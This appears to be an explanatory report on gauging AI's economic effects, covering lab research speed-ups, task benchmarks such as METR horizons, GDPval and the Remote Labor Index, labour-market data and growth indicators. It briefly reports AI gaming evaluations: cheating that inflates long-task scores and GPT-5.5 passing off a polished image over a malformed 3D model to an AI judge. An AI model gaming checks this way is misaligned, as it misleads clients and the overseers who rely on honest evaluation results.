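A fourfold rise in agent time over two months can't be a fourfold rise in research. Agent time adds up the hours of all agents running at once, including those started by other agents, and it counts an hour without progress the same as an hour spent finding a bug. OpenAI found that in the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power to run them.

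### From 52 times faster to twice as fast

Estimates of how much AI actually speeds up work get smaller as the work measured gets closer to research as a whole. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making a small training program run faster without breaking it. On average, models made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. Unlike most research, this task is well defined and has a clear score.

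In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real number is a bit lower because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, The Decoder reports. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

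The best estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic with internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

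With only public data, it is easy to mistake progress made by human researchers for the effect of automated research. On Epoch AI's public index of model capabilities, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. But the acceleration dates from April 2024, when AI agents did very little research, and it coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which people developed.

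### Computing and staff

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation in AI research. The one closest to economics is the capital share, the fraction of research spending that goes to computing. A lab that spends $2 billion on researchers and $8 billion on research computing has a capital share of 80%. This share should rise as AI takes over people's work, but it also rises when a lab trains a bigger model. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest comparing the computing a lab uses to run AI for its own staff with the computing it uses to serve customers.

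The number of researchers could understate how far research has been automated. While AI still needs people to direct it, each researcher becomes more valuable and labs may hire more of them, so headcount would probably not fall until late in the transition.

Measured research productivity also depends on whether agents are counted by their hours or by their cost. Suppose a lab's agents work three hours for every human hour and cost a quarter as much in total as its staff, and its research goes twice as fast. If we count hours, research effort has quadrupled, so research productivity has halved. If we count spending, as Bloom and colleagues do, effort has risen by 25% and productivity by 60%. The speed of research is therefore a safer early indicator than research productivity.

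METR (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for cost, the expenditure horizon, which is the research budget above which people become better value than AI agents. METR illustrates it with a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Suppose agents could get the first 1% for $100, and each further 1% cost them four times as much as the last. They would reach 4% for $8,500, against $10,000 for people, but 5% would cost them $34,100, against $12,500. The horizon would be a little over $10,000, and it would rise as agents improved.

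### What outsiders could check

Companies hold most of the data, and they have reasons to distort it in both directions. A high figure for automation impresses customers and investors, while a low one may keep regulators away. This is what people outside the companies could do about each measure:

| Measure | Where the data are | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Inside companies | Count labelled AI code in public projects |
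| Staff estimates of speed-up | Inside companies | Run a standard survey, with the company's consent |
| Agent hours and spending | Inside companies | Little without access |
| Capital share | Company accounts | Audit the accounts |
| Number of researchers | Inside companies | Estimate it from LinkedIn profiles |
| Expenditure horizon | Public contest results | Repeat the runs |
| Best benchmark scores | Mostly public | Test the released models again |

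Public code gives a partial view. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By the second quarter of 2026, at least 17% of proposed changes involved AI. This counts only changes that carried traces of AI use, and developers can use AI without leaving any. Human reviewers were also writing far fewer comments per line of code. For changes made with AI, the rate had fallen to 36% of its level in early 2024. People may be losing track of what AI is doing, or the code may need less correction.

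Staff surveys are the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the least reliable. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR cited research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Better data would not solve one problem that Chan and colleagues raise with using the automated share of AI research as an indicator. Machines might do nearly all the work while progress still depends on one thing that only people can do, such as choosing the direction. If AI then learned to do that too, progress could speed up enormously while the automated share rose only from, say, 97% to 100%. The pace of research would therefore be a better indicator of this change.

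## What task-level automation data can show

A few companies hold most of the evidence about automated research. For the rest of the economy, outsiders can measure which work tasks AI can do, which ones people use it for, and whether employers are hiring fewer people to do them. Economists also have a formula for forecasting growth from these measurements, so task data might show a transition before GDP does.

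### Tests of what AI can do

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Each model then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the success rate to the human time. The curve treats equal ratios of time as equal steps, so if a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours, which is four times one hour and a quarter of 16.

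Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 129 days, or grown roughly sevenfold a year, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. But METR's confidence interval for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI, and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy".

METR's tasks have since become too easy. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable. By October 2026 Metavert had no horizons to list for the newest leading models. Cheating also inflates the scores on long tasks. Reviewers who checked runs on tasks longer than eight hours rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes.

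Even a reliable eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a day's work in any given job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear rules for success, and the people it times start without prior context, as a new hire would. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own jobs, and each task asks for something like a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert compares the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In 2025 the best model matched or beat the professional nearly half the time, and in updated results the top figure is about 74%.

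The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower number. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their total value at more than $140,000 and the human work at over 6,000 hours, so the average project took about 25 hours and cost about $580. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the paid professional's.

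When the index came out, the best agent passed 6 of its 240 projects (2.5%). Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 passed about 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. With only 240 projects, the margin of error on the later figure is about five percentage points either way, so the rise is too large to be due to chance.

AI that can pass some projects is also not necessarily cheaper than a person. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. A client who tried it on every project would therefore pay up to $950 for each acceptable result (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with $580 for the professional, and would still have to check the failures. A client who knew in advance which projects would succeed could save a great deal.

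The Center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge calibrated on earlier models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges. In one submission, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Human judges are therefore the safer choice when this index is used to settle a forecast.

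On the Remote Labor Index, AI is no worse at projects that take people longer, so the Center could not calculate a time horizon. Agents still can't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but they finish some long ones in minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) confirms that human time predicts difficulty well on METR's own tasks, but we can't extend METR's trend to all remote work.

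Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

### Records of what people use AI for

Since early 2025 Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, which is based on what people ask Claude to do. A classifier matches a sample of conversations to O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and labels each conversation as automation or augmentation. In automation, someone hands over a task with little further input, for example by asking Claude to translate a document, or to edit an email and then make it more casual. In augmentation, the person and Claude work on the task together.

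The share of conversations on Claude's website and apps classified as augmentation rather than automation barely changed between November 2025 (52%) and February 2026 (53%), PPC Land reports. Businesses that build Claude into their own software automate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of their use as automation, compared with about half on the website. By February the business share had fallen sharply, though PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified.

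Flat percentages like these could hide a big change. If people use Claude three times as much and 47% of conversations are still automation, Claude is doing three times as much automated work. People are also moving to other products. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because Claude increasingly works on long tasks by itself. Someone writing a blog post in the chat or Cowork apps typically goes back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the typical session that produces a blog post in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, has a single human prompt.

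In the same report, Anthropic linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The respondents are keen users, though, and about 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

Surveys of the whole workforce are a better guide to how far AI has spread. Employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours from late 2024 to mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, according to figures compiled in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026). The best models matched or beat professionals on most of GDPval's tasks while people used AI for only about 6% of their working time.

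### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI does some of the work in an occupation, employers may need fewer people for it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with, and divided them into five groups.

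Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose about 4%.

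The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. This fits Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which people described few layoffs but reduced hiring (*Working with AI*, 2026). The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude for automation, while employment is flat or rising where they use it for augmentation.

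It is not clear how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution. In a longer sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group. After they adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who had been to college, the gap shrank to 9 points, with a standard error of 5. Graduates may be struggling for other reasons, or AI may mostly affect the jobs graduates do. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and employment in exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. Meng and Chen add that young workers suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before ChatGPT.

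The best evidence that AI is not responsible for young workers' losses in exposed jobs comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, workers who used chatbots had fared the same as similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young workers in exposed Danish jobs had also lost ground, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. If AI were replacing them, we would expect the firms that adopted it to cut back most, unless firms were holding off hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

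Humlum and Vestergaard's data stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone. Results like theirs also rule out less than they seem to. Meng and Chen considered an extreme case in which American employers cut jobs to match every hour that AI saves. Because AI saves only about 2% of hours, the job losses would be small. Meng and Chen found that two US comparisons that showed no clear effect could not rule out even this case. So for now, the absence of large job losses mainly confirms that people have not used AI very much.

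### From tasks to growth

Economists usually turn task data into a growth forecast with a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If an activity takes up a given share of the economy's costs and becomes slightly cheaper to do, then

gain in total factor productivity = share of costs affected × cost saving

Suppose AI can help with tasks that make up 20% of the wage bill, and halves the cost of doing them. Wages are about 60% of all costs, so these tasks are 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of costs. Saving half of that frees 6% of the economy's resources to make other things, so output can rise by about 6%. If this takes a decade, annual growth is about 0.6 percentage points higher.

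That would be far below 30% growth. Humlum and Vestergaard note that the economist Daron Acemoglu, using the same approach, predicted a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. With a 50% saving, his prediction implies that AI affects only about 2% of the wage bill instead of 20%. Both calculations use the same theorem, and the tenfold difference comes from the task data.

We can also apply the formula to what workers report now. If AI saves them 2.2% of their hours, the gain is 2.2% × 0.6, or 1.3%. Spread over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's launch to mid-2026, that is about 0.4 points a year. GDP growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so the gain would not be distinguishable in the headline figure.

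Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. If AI did all human work at no cost, the formula would give a one-time gain of 100% × 0.6, or 60%. But machines that did all the work could also build more machines, so output would keep growing. The formula leaves out this buildup of capital, so it can never predict explosive growth, whatever task data we put into it.

For larger savings, the answer depends on how tasks fit together. Tasks might combine in fixed proportions, so that each product always needs the same amount of every task. Or people might buy so much more of the cheaper work that its share of spending stays the same. Here is the gain in output under each assumption when the affected tasks start at 12% of costs:

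| Cost saving | Hulten's formula | Fixed proportions | Constant share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| 90% | 10.8% | 12.1% | 32% |
| 99% | 11.9% | 13.5% | 74% |

Assumptions about how easily tasks substitute for one another hardly matter when AI saves 10% of the cost of the tasks it affects, but they matter a great deal when it saves 99%. If the affected tasks make up 12% of costs and all tasks must be done in fixed proportions, output can never rise by more than 13.6%, because the other 88% of costs remain. Those other tasks are bottlenecks, as in Baumol's cost disease.

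The formula also gives new tasks no weight, because nobody spent anything on them in the starting year. In Denmark, about 8% of chatbot users whose employers did not promote chatbots said that AI had given them entirely new tasks, such as checking its output or drafting policies for its use. About 17% said so where employers did promote them. Some people who had never used a chatbot also reported new tasks.

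Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* uses a model that sorts each job's tasks into four groups: unchanged, augmented, automated and new. People can enter their own guesses about AI and see the projected results for 2030. In the scenarios where AI roughly doubles US growth, unemployment stays within its historical range, so a forecaster who waited for mass unemployment would miss a large acceleration. Wages and job prospects for knowledge workers get worse only in the scenarios where growth is faster than ever before.

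### More code, few more releases

Software is the best place to check how much output rises when tasks get faster, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

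That suggests the extra changes were not simply broken. But a pull request can be any size, and developers whose employer has told them to produce twice as many have a reason to make smaller ones. The count also doesn't show whether customers got a better product.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

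Fixed proportions between coding and other work can account for these numbers. If coding took 36% of the work behind a release and developers did that part 2.8 times as fast, total work per release would fall to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or 77% of its previous level, and they could make 30% more releases. The gain would be limited because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and talk to users. Much of the new code may also be for small things that nobody needed very much, and the flat downloads are some evidence of this.

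Even a company that has rebuilt its work around AI is limited by human attention. At Anthropic, agents used interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by employees in August 2026. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report more code per person, more sales per salesperson and more contracts processed. They also calculate that employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. People therefore now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents.

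A task measure can rise 180% while output rises 30% and the amount people use rises even less. Releases are therefore a better indicator than code, though they change later.

### Lead time and false alarms

Scores on ability tests rise first, probably by years, because employers can't use a model for a task until the model can do it, and reorganising the work then takes time. But the scores don't show when firms will adopt AI. GDPval's results would look the same whether firms were about to hand over half their office work to AI or would take twenty years to do it.

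Tests also become less informative as models approach the top of their range. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR (2026)). The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but each change of test requires splicing the old and new series, as statisticians do when they add a new product to a price index. The Remote Labor Index has more room for scores to rise, since the best published score is below 20%, and its human judges make it harder to game. It is probably the best ability test to follow over the next few years, although even a score of 100% would cover only freelance projects that a client can describe in a brief.

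A fixed list of tasks leaves out new ones, so it makes human work look closer to disappearing than it is. Price indexes that leave out new goods have the opposite fault of making progress look too slow. Suppose AI takes over 16 hours of someone's 40-hour week, and they spend that time supervising AI agents, which is not on the list. The list shows 40% of the job automated, but the person still works full time. New tasks like this explain how machines could take over most of what people did in 1800 while nearly everyone who wants a job still has one.

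Another problem is that OpenAI, which created GDPval, and Anthropic, which publishes the Economic Index, sell the products they are measuring. The Economic Index covers only Claude's users, who are not typical workers, and in June 2026 Anthropic changed how it samples their conversations. Those conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis on them. A company could also stop publishing when the figures became most interesting.

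The share of working hours that AI saves avoids most of these faults. Surveys can measure it across the whole workforce without AI companies' cooperation, and Hulten's formula converts the hours saved into an output gain. With labor's share of income at 0.6, a 30% rise in output within a year would require AI to save about half of all working hours in that year (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), compared with about 2% now. People misjudge how much time AI saves them, and surveys miss work that AI does with no person involved. But a rise from 2% to 10% would be hard to explain as a reporting error.

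Payroll data change later than the surveys but before the overall job numbers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now updates the main results every month and presents particular groups of workers as a leading indicator for the rest. On its own, a gap among young workers is weak evidence, because an ordinary recession can cause one too. The business cycle would be a much less likely explanation if the gap spread to workers in their thirties and forties while the economy was growing, and if it was widest at the firms that used AI most.

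## A tracker of twelve economic indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes the Canaries dashboard, also runs a Transformation Tracker that rates twelve measures of the US economy by how strongly each points to explosive growth driven by AI. Three of the twelve are GDP growth and two productivity measures calculated from output, so they can't show a change before GDP does. The other nine cover how national income is divided, what businesses invest in, energy use and interest rates, and some of these could move before GDP.

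The tracker in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) focuses on direct measures of economic impact instead of "more leading, speculative indicators", and the lab doesn't present it as an early warning.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The tracker builds on work by the economist William Nordhaus. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he asked whether computers and AI were about to make growth accelerate without limit. For practical purposes, he defined the singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year.

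In his model, an economy produces everything with information capital (computers and software) and one other input, which is mostly labor. If *α* is capital's share of income, then

growth of output = *α* × growth of effective capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labor

Effective capital counts better machines as more machines. If it grows 10% a year while the number of workers stays the same, output grows 4% a year when *α* is 40% and 8% when *α* is 80%. The extra output at the higher *α* would pay for still more machines, so whether growth takes off depends on whether *α* rises as machines become abundant.

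That in turn depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and effective capital per worker rises 32-fold. Capital's share rises to 57% if the elasticity is 1.25 but falls to 22% if it is 0.8, because in the second case workers become the bottleneck and can charge more for what only they can do.

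Nordhaus simulated the case with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines improving 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages rose too, by 200% a year in year 80, although workers' share of income was shrinking toward zero. A singularity would therefore not necessarily make wages fall.

He proposed six tests and applied them to US data up to about 2014:

| Test | Nordhaus's result | In the tracker? |
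|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous, since it is close to 1 | No |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Yes |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive, but about a century away | Yes |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | No |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Yes |
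| Productivity growth missing from the accounts | Negative | No |

The lab left out the elasticity because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It left out the capital-to-output ratio because it could move either way. Companies might build many data centers before these raise output much, which would push the ratio up. But once capital drives growth by itself, each unit would probably produce more and more, and the ratio would fall.

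The last omission is the most serious if GDP would miss a transition. The lab says that regular estimates of missing productivity growth are hard to find, since the national accounts leave it out by definition. It plans to add a measure from GDP-B, its work on what free services are worth to consumers. That would help capture the value of free chatbots, but not unrecorded improvements in what businesses produce.

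Nordhaus looked for those indirectly. If statisticians were understating how fast computers and software improve, the industries that buy them would seem to get more output from the same inputs, so their measured total factor productivity would rise quickly. He found no broad rise of this kind outside information technology. The BEA comparison of industries by AI use is close to a repeat of his test, and its result is more positive but fragile.

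All six tests concern production. Nordhaus also checked the demand side, where Baumol's cost disease operates, using 89 categories of consumer spending going back to 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The tracker has no equivalent test, so it would not show whether spending was moving toward slow-growing goods, as in Trammell's examples.

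### How the lab rates an indicator

Each indicator starts as neutral. The lab then compares its recent values with what might have happened if nothing had changed since 2010:

1. It converts shares to logits, the logarithm of the share divided by the remainder. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 93% counts for about as much as going from 40% to 50%.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last. (A bad year for growth may be followed by another.)
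3. It simulates many artificial histories from this model and fits the model again to each of them, because the original estimate of the trend could be wrong.
4. From each fitted model, it simulates the years after 2019, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level.
5. It compares the average of the last year's real data with the same average in the simulations.

A reading at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations is evidence against transformation. A reading at or above the 80th percentile is mild evidence for it, and one at or above the 95th is strong evidence.

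Step 4 matters most. For example, a share that was 30% in 1997 and rose 0.3 points every year would reach 33.9% in 2010, so the simulations would center on that number. If their 95th percentile were 2.5 points higher, the cut-off for strong evidence would be 36.4%. The share would pass that in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and at 38.7% in 2026 it would still be rated as strong evidence, although its growth had never sped up.

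The lab deliberately chose to count a continuing trend as evidence, and to count a series that had been falling only once it climbs back to a higher level. There is a case for this, since Nordhaus's theory predicts a long, steady rise in the capital share well before growth takes off. But it means that a strong rating is not what most readers would assume.

### Two strong, four mild, six neutral

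On 1 July 2026 the ratings were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total factor productivity and in labor productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector; growth in energy consumption |

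The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the May count as two strong indicators, three mild, seven neutral and none contradictory. Taking the twelve together, the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Only the rating for interest rates changed between the June and July versions. The June version, *Tracking the economic singularity*, from when the project was still called the "Takeoff Tracker", rated them neutral. The July page rates them mild but describes them in exactly the same words, so the series may have moved only slightly across a cut-off.

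Six of the twelve indicators are at or above the 80th percentile. If nothing had changed since 2010, each would have a 20% chance of being that high, so we would expect 2.4 of them to be by luck. If the indicators were also independent, six or more would be that high only about 2% of the time.

The twelve indicators aren't independent. A boom in software spending raises both software measures, and output growth affects both productivity measures. The two indicators rated strong are also, by the lab's own description, continuing their historical upward trends. Without them, four of the remaining ten are rated mild, when two would be expected by chance. Even if the indicators were independent, four or more mild ratings would occur by chance about one time in eight.

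The ratings do suggest an investment boom in computing. The boom is real, but it has happened before, and the dot-com boom did not lead to explosive growth. Information processing equipment fell as a share of business equipment from 2000 to 2015 and has now recovered to its level in the early 2000s, just after the dot-com boom.

The equipment measure values the existing stock at current prices, so when an equivalent chip gets cheaper, the chips that companies already own lose value. Rapid progress in chips could hold the share down while computing power rose sharply.

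### Capital's share of income

Income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of capital, as profit, rent or interest. If machines did all the work, capital's share would approach 100%. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%, so a rising share should give warning well before growth gets that high.

The US share rose about half a percentage point a year after 2000. Nordhaus calculated that at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. To go from about 40% to 80% in ten years, it would have to rise 4 points a year, more than eight times as fast.

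He didn't know why the share was rising, and thought his figures probably overstated the change. His measure of capital income includes depreciation, mineral royalties, all the income of people who run their own businesses, and some pay. Other economists have attributed much of the rise to housing or to measurement errors.

The capital share could also rise sharply without a boom in output. Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up 12% of an economy's costs and does them for 5% less than workers did. Productivity rises by only 0.6%, which would be hard to see in GDP. But if labor previously received 60% of income and capital 40%, capital's share rises to about 52% before wages and prices adjust, which would be a large change for workers.

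Capital's share of income can also fail to show an AI transition, because it can fall even as technology improves. This happens if AI makes machines abundant but some human work remains essential, so the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1.

### Capital all the way down the supply chain

An industry can look highly automated because its suppliers employ the workers. The network-adjusted private capital share corrects for this by measuring the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain.

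Say an electronics company sells a device for $100. It spends $40 on parts, pays $30 in wages, and pays $30 to the owners of its capital. The parts maker pays $10 of its $40 in wages and $30 to its owners. Capital gets $60 of the $100, so the network-adjusted capital share is 60%, although the electronics company splits its own $60 evenly between workers and owners.

At 100%, nobody in the supply chain earns a wage, because machines make the product, the machines that make it, the parts and the electricity. If the product is itself a machine that can do all this work, its numbers can grow without people, as fast as it can copy itself. Trammell's argument for explosive growth relies on this kind of robot economy. At 90%, doubling output would still take twice as much of the human work behind the remaining 10%, unless that work also became more productive.

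The lab tracks this share for electronics and for whichever sector it is highest in. Electronics is probably the better guide, because a sector that owns valuable mineral deposits could score high from the deposits' earnings without being close to running itself.

In July the electronics share was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share was below its peak from earlier in the century. These two neutral ratings are probably more informative than the strong ones, because the theory requires a self-replicating industry, whereas businesses can buy a lot of software for many reasons.

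### Energy

Energy use is measured in physical units, so it needs no price index and avoids most of the measurement problems that new goods cause. If output grew 30% in a year and the energy needed per unit of output fell 5%, energy use would rise about 23%, which would be easy to detect.

A transition might need much less energy than that. Nordhaus calculated that the power needed for a given amount of computing had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, a 1940s computer, and thought that miniaturization could overcome physical limits on growth. The lab expects rapid automation to use a lot of energy even if efficiency improves quickly, because so many machines would have to be built and run.

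Of the two energy series, growth in total energy consumption is so far around its historical average, while growth in electricity generation is slightly above its own. Electricity should respond to AI first, since data centers run on it. If AI used 3% of a country's electricity and that amount doubled in a year, total generation would grow about 3%, other things equal. But electric cars, new factories or a hot summer could produce a similar rise. The lab tests generation, not capacity, though capacity would probably rise earlier because companies have to build power plants before they can use them.

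### What interest rates should do

The real interest rate is the only one of the twelve indicators that depends directly on what people expect. It could therefore move years before a transition, and it is available every trading day. The tracker uses the yield on ten-year Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with prices.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out why the prospect of transformative AI should raise this rate:

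1. People who expect to be much richer in ten years will value an extra dollar then less than an extra dollar now.
2. They therefore want to save less and borrow more today.
3. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest.
4. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so fear of extinction raises the rate too.

In the simplest version of the Euler equation behind Trammell and Jones's welfare estimates, the real interest rate equals consumption growth divided by a measure of people's willingness to shift spending between years, plus time preference. With that measure at 1 and time preference at 1%, consumption growth of 1% implies an interest rate of 2%. Economists usually put the measure between 0.2 and 2, so growth of 30% could imply an interest rate anywhere from 16% to 151%.

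These figures assume that everyone is certain. Here is what the same model gives for a ten-year bond if consumption normally grows 1% a year, and investors see some chance either of growth jumping to 30% from the sixth year or of extinction within the ten years:

| Chance investors give the event | Yield, growth boom | Yield, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
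| 50% | 6.8% | 8.9% |

A one in ten chance of a boom adds less than a percentage point to the ten-year real yield. Ten-year TIPS yielded more than 4% in 2000 and less than zero in 2021, so a rise of that size would be easy to miss. Moderate yields are good evidence that investors don't think a boom is likely within ten years, but not that they rule it out.

In late 2023 Chow and colleagues said real interest rates in advanced economies were not far from 2%. By July 2026 the lab described the ten-year real rate as elevated, but not decisively outside its historical distribution. This mild rating means more than it would for a series that was already rising, because real rates had been falling for decades and the ten-year rate had to climb back above its 2010 trend level to be rated elevated.

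Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, and found that higher yields came before faster growth. They acknowledge that these are only correlations and that the data points overlap. The US data run from 1999 to 2022, so they cover only two separate ten-year periods. Chow and colleagues also report that higher expected growth raises real rates, based on professional forecasts for 89 countries and on changes in growth expectations caused by new patents.

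Their earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), concluded from low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong.

### Why rates might not give the signal

Markets can be wrong if the people who expect a transition aren't the ones who set bond prices. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates. A few thousand engineers may be sure that a transition is coming, but pension funds, banks and foreign governments hold far more Treasury debt. Betting against a price that seems wrong is normally a way to profit, but it works poorly here because the profit would arrive when money mattered much less or after everyone had died.

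Uncertainty can also push interest rates down, because people who aren't sure how AI will affect them may save more as a precaution. In Chow and colleagues' formula, expected growth of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points gives a rate of only 3%, the same as certain growth of 2%. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. But in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca found that a race to build up wealth before AI arrives could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough.

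Nordhaus expected real interest rates to fall to zero as growth accelerated, whereas the tracker assumes they would rise. It is therefore uncertain whether a rise or a fall would signal a transition.

Chow and colleagues concede that if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever, people who expect to be richer have no reason to save less, and interest rates stay where they are. In that case, GDP growth and interest rates could both fail to rise during the transition. Fear of extinction would still raise rates, so a rise alone can't show whether investors expect growth or extinction.

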